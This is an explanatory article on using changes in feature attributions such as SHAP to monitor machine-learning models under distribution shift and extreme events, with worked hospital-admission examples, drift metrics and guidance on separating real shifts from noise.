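# Using changes in model explanations to test models under distribution shift and extreme events

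## Attributions, distribution shift and the limits of accuracy scores

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Once the model is in use, new cases may drift away from the old ones, and its predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. The usual check compares predictions with true outcomes, called "labels", so it works only once the outcomes are known. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also tried a label-free check, which needs no labels for the new cases. It uses *feature attributions*, which measure how much each input (or "feature") contributed to one output of the model. An analyst computes attributions for recent cases and compares them with those from a reference window, the period or dataset that serves as the baseline. The analyst treats a large difference as a sign of trouble.

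Such a check would be most useful where failures are serious and examples are few, as with floods, market crashes or the first weeks of an epidemic. Whether it helps depends on what attributions measure, what sort of change has happened, and how soon ordinary accuracy scores would have revealed the same problem. For example, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a model for the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. The model uses a patient's age, means of arrival, complaint, vital signs and medical history to predict, at first assessment, whether the hospital will admit them.

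### What an attribution is

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six existing attribution methods under one definition. Each method splits the model's output for a single case into a base value, which is the prediction when no features are known, and one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one such split has three properties they wanted: the numbers add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller number. That split is the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee called their version, and the methods that approximate it, SHAP.

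For feature *i* the rule reads

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *p* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction the model would make if it knew only the features in *S*. The square bracket is what feature *i* adds when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of joining in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*, so the attribution is an average over orders.

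With two features the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an admission model uses only age and means of arrival, and an 85-year-old comes in by ambulance. With nothing known, the model predicts the average chance of admission, 30%. With only the age known it predicts 40%, with only the ambulance 50%, and with both 80%. (The numbers are invented.) There are two orders, each with weight one half:

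- Age adds 10 points if it joins first (40 − 30) and 30 points if it joins second (80 − 50). Its attribution is 20 points.
- The ambulance adds 20 points if it joins first (50 − 30) and 40 if it joins second (80 − 40). Its attribution is 30 points.

The two attributions sum to 50 points, which is the distance from the base value of 30% to the prediction of 80%.

A model that expects two inputs cannot run on one, so somebody must choose how to represent a feature that is "not known". Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, describe two common methods. One averages the prediction over the values that the missing feature takes in some background data, and the other substitutes a fixed baseline value. If the baseline is a 30-year-old who walked in, the four predictions might be 5%, 25%, 35% and 80%. Age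 then gets 32.5 points and the ambulance 42.5, although the patient, the model and the prediction are the same as before. Anyone who compares attributions over time therefore has to keep the background data or baseline fixed, or they will change for reasons unrelated to the new cases.

The other practical difficulty is the amount of computation that exact Shapley values require. It grows exponentially with the number of features, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. Two features make four groups, and twenty make over a million. Most software estimates the values instead, which adds some noise.

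Two other kinds of attribution recur in this literature. A gradient-based attribution measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly, which takes little computation for a neural network. DeepLIFT, a closely related method that Lundberg and Lee connect to Shapley values, takes the difference between the output and a reference output and passes it back through the network's layers to the inputs.

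A learned mask comes from a second model trained to weight each part of the input by how much the first model's prediction depends on it. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) use masks that assign a weight to every edge in a graph, which is a network of points joined by edges.

The Shapley formula uses the model's predictions but not the true outcomes. The method therefore needs no labels, and an attribution can accurately explain a wrong prediction.

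### Three ways in which data can change

Write *X* for what the hospital knows about a patient on arrival and *Y* for what happens, admission or discharge.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given kind of patient stays the same. For example, suppose a new walk-in clinic opens nearby and people with minor injuries stop coming to the emergency department. The department's patients are now older and sicker on average, but an 85-year-old with chest pain is as likely to be admitted as last year.

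In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes while the kinds of patients with each outcome stay the same. For example, a bad winter raises the share of patients who need a bed, but both the admitted patients and those sent home resemble their counterparts from other winters. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) describes both covariate shift and label shift as re-weightings of the old population, with weights that depend only on the inputs in covariate shift and only on the outcome in label shift.

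In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Suppose the hospital opens a day unit and sends home patients it would once have kept overnight. The same kinds of patients still arrive with the same complaints, but the correct prediction for them is now different.

The types of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest, because label shift can also change the inputs and what they predict. Suppose a hospital admits 30% of its patients, and 60% of those admitted came by ambulance, compared with 20% of those sent home. Then 56% of ambulance patients are admitted. If the admission rate rises to 50% and the two groups otherwise stay the same, that figure becomes 75%. Pure label shift has changed how strongly arrival by ambulance predicts admission. It has also raised the share of patients arriving by ambulance from 32% to 40%, which the hospital can see without knowing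 any outcomes. In this sense, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) classes label shift as partly visible without labels, covariate shift as visible, and concept shift as invisible.

In practice, different kinds of distribution shift tend to occur together. When COVID-19 reached Southampton, Duckworth and colleagues recorded fewer walk-ins, older patients and a jump in the admission rate at the same time. They could not readily tell whether their model lost performance because the inputs had changed or because the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), critics have long objected that assuming only covariate shift, or only label shift, is too narrow for many practical tasks.

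The terms are also used inconsistently. "Data drift" usually means a change in the inputs, "prior probability shift" means label shift, and "concept drift" normally means concept shift. But *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in how well the model performs, whatever the cause.

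A shift also need not do harm. If the patients who stay away are the ones the model found hard, its accuracy goes up.

### Extreme events

An extreme event is a rare event with large consequences, at or beyond the edge of the data the model learned from. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that the literature has no single definition but commonly treats observations in the tails of the distribution as extreme. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events*, choose one measured quantity, such as wave height or a portfolio's losses, set a threshold far out in its tail, and call the system extreme whenever the quantity reaches that threshold. For the hospital, the quantity might be the number of daily arrivals.

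An extreme event can occur without a distribution shift. A once-in-a-century flood can come from the same distribution that produced the last fifty quiet years. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) specifically addresses this case, where the distribution stays the same but the new point lies far from anything in the training sample. Flexible models such as neural networks fail there because they assume almost nothing about how the data arise. This works well between known points but leaves the model's behaviour arbitrary where there are none. A monitor built to detect shifts may have nothing to detect, or only one unusual day among hundreds.

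### Why accuracy can be late

**Outcomes can arrive late or not at all.** Solozobov gives the delay as days or weeks for card fraud, which surfaces when customers complain, and as months to years for insurance claims. Clinical outcomes can also take years. A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lent to. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that the model's own decisions therefore limit the evidence available to evaluate it. The delay hardly matters for the admission model, because the department knows by the end of the visit whether the patient got a bed.

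Overall accuracy can barely change even when a model gets much worse on rare cases. Suppose 99% of cases are ordinary and 1% are extreme. If the model's accuracy stays at 95% on the ordinary cases but falls from 90% to 40% on the extreme ones, its overall accuracy falls only from 94.95% to 94.45%.

| | Ordinary cases correct (of 9,900) | Extreme cases correct (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
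| Before | 9,405 | 90 | 94.95% |
| After | 9,405 | 40 | 94.45% |

The model has become useless where it matters most, but its overall score has dropped by only half a percentage point. The difference in score between two samples of this size has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a cautious analyst would not see the drop as cause for concern.

In the same table, accuracy on the hundred extreme cases alone falls by 50 points, with a standard error of under 6, so the drop is obvious without attributions. For rare classes, Prati and de Faria similarly recommend a score that gives every class equal weight. Applied to the two groups here, that score would fall from 92.5% to 67.5%. An attribution alarm should therefore be compared with accuracy on the extreme cases alone, as soon as their labels exist. A study that shows attributions changing while *overall* accuracy stays the same has used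 a weak baseline. An attribution monitor that pools all 10,000 cases also dilutes the extreme hundred, just as overall accuracy does.

Scoring extreme cases separately can mislead if analysts select those cases by their outcome, because a forecaster who always predicts calamity then looks good. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that added a constant 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. But over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35 for the best forecast. Selecting cases by something known beforehand, such as the forecast itself, removes the distortion.

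**There may be few or no extreme cases to score.** Prati and de Faria calculate that if a rare kind of case makes up a share *p* of the stream and cases arrive independently, a window of *W* cases contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^*W*. For *p* = 1% and a window of 100 cases, that is 37%. A 95% chance of including at least one requires a window of about 300 cases when *p* = 1% and about 3,000 when *p* = 0.1%. Any delay in receiving labels adds to the length of the window.

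A window of cases is much more likely to miss a class when that class arrives in bursts, as extremes often do. Prati and de Faria simulated classes that each made up about 8% of a stream. A window of 60 cases should lack a given class less than 1% of the time if arrivals are independent, but with bursts, the windows lacked it 57.6% of the time.

An accuracy score can't be based on one case either. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (2026), a review of models that derive local detail from coarse climate simulations, notes that examples of extreme weather are also few by definition and that evaluations have seldom focused on them, though more studies now do.

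An attribution monitor clearly avoids only the first of these three obstacles, because it doesn't need outcomes. It still needs cases, but an analyst can partly make up for their scarcity by inventing extreme inputs and computing the model's attributions for them, which requires no true outcomes.

### Harm, coverage and lead time

Whether a warning came early depends on which measure of performance it is meant to anticipate. Accuracy is one of several, and they can move in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues built an admission model on 2016 and 2017 data from a hospital in Western Australia and ran it unchanged over the next six years. Mean accuracy rose from 0.814 to 0.830, while the gap between predicted and actual admissions per day grew from 0.04 beds to an average of 7.42.

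The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each patient's predicted probability falls, while the bed forecast adds up the probabilities. With about 200 patients a day, an error of three or four percentage points per patient, all in the same direction, is enough to produce the gap. Accuracy monitoring would have shown an improvement even though the model was no longer much use for planning beds.

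Some studies aim to preserve a different quantity, *conformal coverage*. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a stated rate, say 90%. The analyst takes held-out cases with known outcomes, scores how poorly the model's probabilities fit each true outcome, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores stay under. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score is within the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the guarantee holds even for a very poor model, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks that condition. The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses. For example, coverage of 90.5%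 on ordinary cases and 40% on the extreme 1% still averages about 90%. Szandala and Raczkowski prefer coverage to accuracy for timing a model's decline because its confidence falls before its top answer changes. Checking coverage requires labels, as checking accuracy does.

*Harm onset* is the time when the chosen performance measure is judged to have fallen, and *lead time* is harm onset minus the time of the alarm. If attributions trigger an alarm on day 40 and coverage fails on day 52, the lead time is 12 days. If the alarm comes on day 60 instead, the lead time is −8 days.

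A negative lead can still be useful. If labels take 30 days to arrive, harm that begins on day 52 can't affect any accuracy score before day 82. The alarm on day 60 therefore comes eight days after the harm begins but 22 days before the score could reveal it. Any other monitor that doesn't need labels, such as one that tracks only the inputs, has the same advantage over the score. The lead also means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm every week will raise one before every disaster, whether or not it detected anything.

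### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers and product descriptions make three different claims for attributions, often in adjoining sentences.

One claim is that attributions *detect a shift*. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) define an explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of attributions on reference data and on new data, and test whether a classifier can tell the two apart. They cite proofs that nobody can reliably estimate a model's performance on shifted data without labels or further assumptions, and they do not claim that their detector avoids this limit.

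A stronger claim is that attributions track lost performance, changing a lot when the model gets much worse and little when a shift is harmless. Detecting a shift does not establish this. If walk-in patients disappear, attributions for means of arrival may change a great deal while the model performs as well as ever for the remaining patients. Conversely, a new admission policy can ruin the predictions without changing any attribution. Decker and colleagues consider it unclear under which conditions monitoring attributions can reliably signal a real loss of performance.

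The claim with the most practical value is that attributions change before performance falls. To support it, a study has to date both the alarm and the onset of harm, and show that the alarm comes first more often than chance and false alarms would explain. It is also the claim that people assert most casually. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, a 2022 paper on a commercial monitoring service, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues write that attribution drift "can be an early indication of degradation in the model quality". Duckworth and colleagues suggest that tracking SHAP values could prompt retraining before performance drops significantly. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) found that earlier studies had asked whether attributions change but had left open whether they change first.

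## How changes in explanations are measured and separated from noise

To test any of these claims, an analyst needs to measure how far attributions have moved and estimate how far they would have moved without a distribution shift. The literature often uses "stability" for two different kinds of measure. One compares the attributions of nearly identical cases to measure how fragile the explanation method is. The other, used in monitoring, compares attributions in a reference window with those in new data.

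### Comparing nearly identical inputs

In the earlier example, the 85-year-old who came by ambulance had attributions of 20 points for age and 30 for the ambulance. If the prediction for an 86-year-old is still 80% but the attributions are 26 and 24, one year of age has reversed the order of the two features.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the worst case in a small neighbourhood:

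$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, and the double bars give the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, both attributions changed by 6 points, so the explanation moved by √(36 + 36), or about 8.5 points, for one year of age. The maximum ratio is therefore at least about 8.5. Finding the exact maximum would require checking every neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited the search to 200 evaluations, or 40 for slower methods, so their estimates are lower bounds.

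Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le r}\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|$$

If no neighbour within a year is worse, the score is again 8.5. It depends on the radius *r* that the analyst picks, and the Lipschitz ratio depends on units: with age in decades, 8.5 becomes 85. Relative input stability avoids the problem of units by using proportional changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, define it as

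$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where the neighbours *x′* must receive the same predicted class and the divisions run feature by feature. The attributions changed by 30% and 20%, a vector of length 0.36, while age changed by 1.2%. The score is about 31, and despite the name a higher score means a less stable explanation. The small constant ε_min keeps the lower part of the fraction away from zero, but nothing protects the upper part. An attribution that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 points counts as a change of 100%.

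Common explanation methods did badly on all these measures in early tests. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient-based explanation changed markedly. They had searched for the worst-case alteration, but random noise better represents the inputs a monitor will receive. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested random noise in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 steps, on what is normally a scale of 256. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three explanation methods they tried. Deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further.

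Attributions can be fragile even when the explanation method has not failed. In a strongly curved model, the gradient differs between two nearby points, and Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the methods measured it correctly at both. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so this kind of fragility cannot occur. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation *should* change between two similar inputs if the model processes them differently internally, even when it gives the same answer. They therefore also divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal activity or in its output. An explainer used for monitoring has to respond to real changes in how the model works, so the steadiest one is not necessarily the best.

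### Comparing a reference window with new data

A window contains many cases, so the analyst first has to summarise them. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026), which proposes a monitoring framework, averages the absolute size of each feature's attributions over all cases, then divides each average by the total to get shares that sum to 1. Below, *a* denotes the shares in the reference window and *b* those in the new data.

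Suppose the admission model has four features, with these invented shares:

| | Age | Means of arrival | Complaint | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window (*a*) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| New data (*b*) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Age has lost most of its weight and vital signs have gained it. Five common metrics turn the change into a single number.

**Spearman rank correlation** compares the two rankings. With *R* and *R′* as a feature's rank before and after, and *p* features,

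$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (R_i-R'_i)^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Age falls from first to third, arrival rises from second to first, complaint falls from third to fourth and vital signs rise from fourth to second. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

**Top-*k* Jaccard overlap** compares only the sets of the *k* largest features, *A* and *B*:

$$J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

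For *k* = 2 the sets are {age, arrival} and {arrival, vital signs}. They share one feature out of three, so the overlap is 1/3.

**Cosine similarity** measures the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{0.2425}{0.604\times 0.524}\approx 0.77$$

**Total variation distance** is the amount of share that has moved from some features to others:

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_i|a_i-b_i|=\tfrac12(0.30+0.05+0+0.25)=0.30$$

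**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG)** comes from the evaluation of search engines, and Nigenda and colleagues use it in Amazon's monitoring service. It ranks the features by the new data but scores that ranking with the old shares, and gives lower positions less weight. If π′(*r*) is the feature in position *r* in the new data and π(*r*) the feature in that position in the reference window,

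$$NDCG=\frac{\sum_r a_{\pi'(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_r a_{\pi(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}$$

The new order is arrival, vital signs, age, complaint. Their old shares are 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15. Dividing these by 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32 respectively and adding the results gives 0.646. The same calculation for the old order gives 0.786, so NDCG is 0.646/0.786, or about 0.82.

| Metric | No change | This change | Worst possible from this reference |
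|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The scores differ partly because they are on different scales. An NDCG of 0.82 is about halfway between no change, which scores 1, and a complete reversal of the ranking, which would score 0.65 here. An analyst who used 0.8 as the cut-off for every similarity score would therefore raise an alarm on three of them but not on NDCG. Amazon's service, which sets its NDCG alert at 0.9, would raise one. NDCG also depends on which window is the reference, and the same two windows score 0.89 when the new data is the reference.

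The metrics also measure different things. Spearman, Jaccard and NDCG use only the order of the new attributions. If the shares had gone from (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.10), all three would give a perfect 1, although age had lost almost two fifths of its weight. Total variation would be 0.19. Spearman can also exaggerate small changes, because it counts every swap of neighbours equally. When two minor features with shares of 0.11 and 0.09 trade places, it drops to 0.8, while total variation is only 0.02 and NDCG stays above 0.99. Jaccard depends heavily on *k*. In the main example it is 0 for the top feature, 1/3 for the top two, 1/2 for the top three and necessarily 1 for all four. It also ignores order within the set. When Zafar and colleagues perturbed data from a US survey of household spending, a random forest kept the same ten most important features, a Jaccard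 overlap of 100%, but only two of them kept their exact rank.

Two more numbers describe one window at a time, and the analyst compares them afterwards. Entropy measures how widely the attributions are spread over the features:

$$H(b)=-\sum_i b_i\log_2 b_i$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight, and 2 bits when four features share it equally. Here it rises from 1.65 to 1.93 bits. The share of the top feature, max *bᵢ*, falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Neither measure depends on which feature has the largest share. If age and vital signs had exchanged their shares, both numbers would have stayed the same, even though the model would be relying on something quite different.

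The summary also discards information. Converting attributions to shares removes their overall size, so if every attribution doubles, the table doesn't change. Taking absolute values removes direction, so a feature that used to raise predictions by 10 points and now lowers them by 10 looks unchanged. An average can also stay the same while the values behind it change. If means of arrival used to contribute 5 points for every patient, and now contributes 50 points for one patient in ten and nothing for the rest, the average is still 5. An analyst studying extreme events would most want to see this kind of change. For this reason, the classifier-based detector of Mougan and colleagues compares whole distributions of attributions. An analyst with enough cases can also compute the metrics on the extreme cases alone.

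Some researchers combine several metrics into one index. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, averages cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and a language model's rating of how well two verbal explanations agree. In the worked example, cosine similarity would contribute 0.77 and Spearman correlation 0. The average hides this disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the sizes or the order changed. Baviskar hypothesises that the index gives early warning, but the formal condition is that it must fall by more than the model's performance score. Meeting this condition would not show that the index fell first, because it compares the sizes of the two falls, not their timing.

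### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

All these metrics describe how features contribute to the model's predictions, but an analyst who has labels can instead measure how they contribute to its errors. The Shapley formula stays the same, but *v(S)* becomes the loss (a penalty for a bad prediction) when the model is given only the features in *S*. A common choice is the log loss, −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

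For the 85-year-old, the predicted chance of admission rose from 30% with neither feature known to 80% with both. If the hospital admitted the patient, the loss falls from 1.204 to 0.223. Age accounts for −0.379 of that change and the ambulance for −0.602, so both features helped. If the hospital sent the patient home, the loss rises from 0.357 to 1.609, and the attributions are +0.535 for age and +0.718 for the ambulance. The ordinary attributions are the same in both cases, at 20 percentage points for age and 30 for the ambulance.

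Loss attributions can therefore reveal some concept shifts that ordinary attributions can't. Once the hospital's new day unit lets it send more patients home, the model's predictions and their ordinary attributions stay the same, but the ambulance feature starts to increase the loss instead of reducing it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists SAGE as a method that computes Shapley values of the loss for a whole dataset.

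A loss attribution requires labels, so it cannot be available earlier than an accuracy score computed from the same labels. It is mainly useful for diagnosis. It can point to the feature behind a failure, and it can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the total loss, for example when one feature starts to do harm while another becomes more useful.

### Why attributions change when nothing has shifted

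**Random sampling.** Many explainers estimate attributions from random samples, so two runs on the same case give different numbers. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. For every feature this gives a spread of attributions rather than one value. They measured how well the spreads *p* and *q* of two features separate with

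$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

which is 0 when the spreads coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. If both are bell curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart, *d* is about 0.81. They call a ranking *k*-stable if every pair among its top *k* features is separated by more than a chosen threshold.

SHAP was generally steadier than LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of a case. For random forests on two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same values in every run. On the other two, its lower-ranked features overlapped more. Changes in their order will look like drift under a metric that gives the whole ranking equal weight, such as Spearman. Zafar and colleagues dropped LIME from their framework because they could not have told its random variation from a shift in the data.

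Averaging explanations over *n* cases shrinks the standard deviation of the sampling noise by a factor of √*n*. The average over a large window can therefore be reliable even if each explanation is rough. Averaging helps much less when there are only a handful of extreme cases.

Changing the background data or baseline can shift the attributions for every case in the same direction, so averaging over cases doesn't remove the effect. Sarpong and Commey cite a test in which attributions for the same model and input differed in sign for most features, depending on whether the baseline was all zeros or an average. They don't regard this as an error, because each baseline corresponds to a different question, such as "Why 80% rather than the hospital's average?" or "Why 80% rather than the chance for a healthy 30-year-old?"

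Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, a set of safety tests for image classifiers, turn this dependence into an "attribution drift score". In spite of its name, the score does not measure drift over time. It takes one image, computes attributions against a black baseline and against a blurred copy of the image, and reports the distance between the two:

$$ADS=\|a^{(1)}-a^{(2)}\|$$

The attributions come from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image. Mahato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00 between the score and the error rate under deliberate attack, across combinations of five networks and three datasets. They interpret this as a sign that the score adds independent information. However, an uninformative score would also show no correlation, and they do not test the score against failures on shifted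 data.

They also report that adding a training term that acts on the spread of the gradients lowers the score. Their tables support this only weakly. A simple network trained on handwritten digits without the term scores 2.93 in one table and 16.64 in another, and the main reported improvement, to 1.73, is measured from the higher figure. Of the 12 combinations that appear both with and without the term, the score is lower with it in six and higher in six.

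**Unrealistic inputs.** If the features depend on each other, filling in the missing ones from the background can produce unrealistic combinations. An admission model might have to score a 4-year-old with the medical history of an 85-year-old. Its training data included no such patient, so its output is arbitrary, but that output still enters the attribution. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over the background and using only values that fit the known features give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but can give very different ones when they are not. Using only values that fit requires a second model of how the features depend on each other, and that model may be wrong too.

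This weakness grows under distribution shift, because the combinations become less realistic as new patients differ more from the old background. Part of the change in attributions may then reflect how the model behaves on combinations that no real patient has.

A standard test of an explanation deletes the features it ranks highest and checks whether the prediction collapses. But the prediction may collapse because an input with missing features is unlike anything in the training data. The survey describes a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the features from all the data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random deletions. ROAR is one of the more defensible tests, but also one of the most computationally demanding, because every comparison requires training a new model.

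Two attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey point out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. They would call a disagreement substantive only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat missing features the same way, and have small sampling errors.

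A monitor applies the same attribution method to both windows, so it matters less if methods disagree about the level of an attribution than if they disagree about how much it changed. If SHAP shows a large change between two windows and integrated gradients shows none, whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on which method the analyst chose.

A model's builder can manipulate its explanations because explainers such as LIME and the sampling version of SHAP query the model on unrealistic inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such attacks. As Sarpong and Commey describe the method, the model discriminates in decisions about real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial cases these explainers generate, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination. This is a concern for a regulator who relies on attributions from a supplier, but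 a team that monitors its own model has little reason to worry about it. Outsiders who control the inputs can also manipulate explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a picture of a truck so that the explanation pointed to a cloud above the truck while the label stayed correct.

### Telling a shift from noise

The analyst can easily remove some of the noise by keeping the background data, model version and settings fixed across all windows. This makes the windows comparable, but it doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic combinations. The analyst can also repeat the comparison using a background drawn from the new data for both windows. If the change disappears, it depended on the choice of background.

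For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP can compute SHAP values exactly, without sampling. For other models, the analyst can run the explainer several times on the same cases, average the results and use the spread between runs to estimate the error. The analyst can also follow Conti and colleagues and compare only the part of the ranking that is stable across runs.

None of this removes the variation between patients. Different patients arrive in any two ordinary weeks, so the average attributions differ even if every attribution is exact. Total variation is especially easy to misread because it can't be negative, so chance differences always push it above zero. Suppose that each of the four shares varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.20 and that the analyst knows the reference averages exactly. With no shift, the expected total variation is then about 0.06 for a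 window of 25 patients, 0.03 for 100 and 0.006 for 2,500. Chance alone would therefore often produce a reading of 0.05 in a window of 25 patients, but almost never in one of 2,500.

The remedy is a *null distribution*: the range of values that the metric takes when nothing has shifted. It requires no formula, only past data from a period when the model worked normally:

1. Set aside cases that the model did not train on, and use part of them as the reference window.
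2. Divide the rest into batches of the same size as the windows to be monitored.
3. Compute the attributions and the metric for every batch, exactly as for new data.
4. Set the alarm at a value that only a small share of these batches exceeds, for example 1%.

With a 1% level and weekly windows, a false alarm should occur about once every two years. If the analyst watches seven metrics at 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 7% a week, so the analyst has to use the same batches to set a level for all seven together.

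If the analyst forms batches by shuffling cases randomly, every batch will resemble an average of the whole year, whereas real weeks differ because of holidays, heat and influenza. A threshold set from shuffled batches will be too tight, and the monitor will repeatedly flag ordinary seasonal changes. Batches of consecutive days preserve this variation, but a year provides only 52 weeks, too few to estimate a 1% threshold precisely. If the past data contain no extreme weeks, the null distribution covers only ordinary conditions, and the change in explanations during a storm will exceed the threshold whether or not the model is failing.

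When windows are very large, even a trivial difference between them will exceed what chance would produce. Nigenda and colleagues therefore test whether the inputs in two windows differ by more than a user-set tolerance. The same approach works for attributions.

Nigenda and colleagues also show how to count false alarms, but for a measure of bias between groups rather than for attributions. Using US census data, they set an acceptable range that contained the true value, so any alarm was false, and ran the alarm procedure 100 times for each sample size. With about 2,000 cases, false alarms almost disappeared. With about 200, the service's default sample size, the procedure was right more than 80% of the time, so nearly one run in five could still have produced a false alarm.

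A detector's successes are hard to interpret without a count of its false alarms on undisturbed data. Zafar and colleagues' framework flagged the model for an audit in all 22 combinations of data, disturbance and model that they report, including several in which the model's performance had barely changed. They acknowledge that the framework may produce false alarms, but they did not run it on undisturbed data, so we can't tell from the 22 alarms whether it separates shifted data from ordinary data.

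### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

An explainer that assigns 20 points to age and 30 to arriving by ambulance for every patient, including a 30-year-old who walked in, would get a perfect score on every stability metric in this section, whether the metric compares similar inputs or different periods. Yeh and colleagues show formally that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, even though it contains no information about the model.

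Stability therefore has to be checked against *fidelity*, which is how well an attribution reflects what actually drives the output. Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite, infidelity:

$$INFD(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi(x)-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

*I* is a change to the input that the analyst draws from a chosen set, such as setting some features to a baseline. The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, the second is the actual change, and the score is the average squared gap between them. Suppose the model gives the 30-year-old a 5% chance of admission and the average patient has 30%. Removing all the information about this patient raises the prediction by 25 points, but the constant explainer predicts a fall of 50 points. The gap is 75 points, and its square is 5,625.

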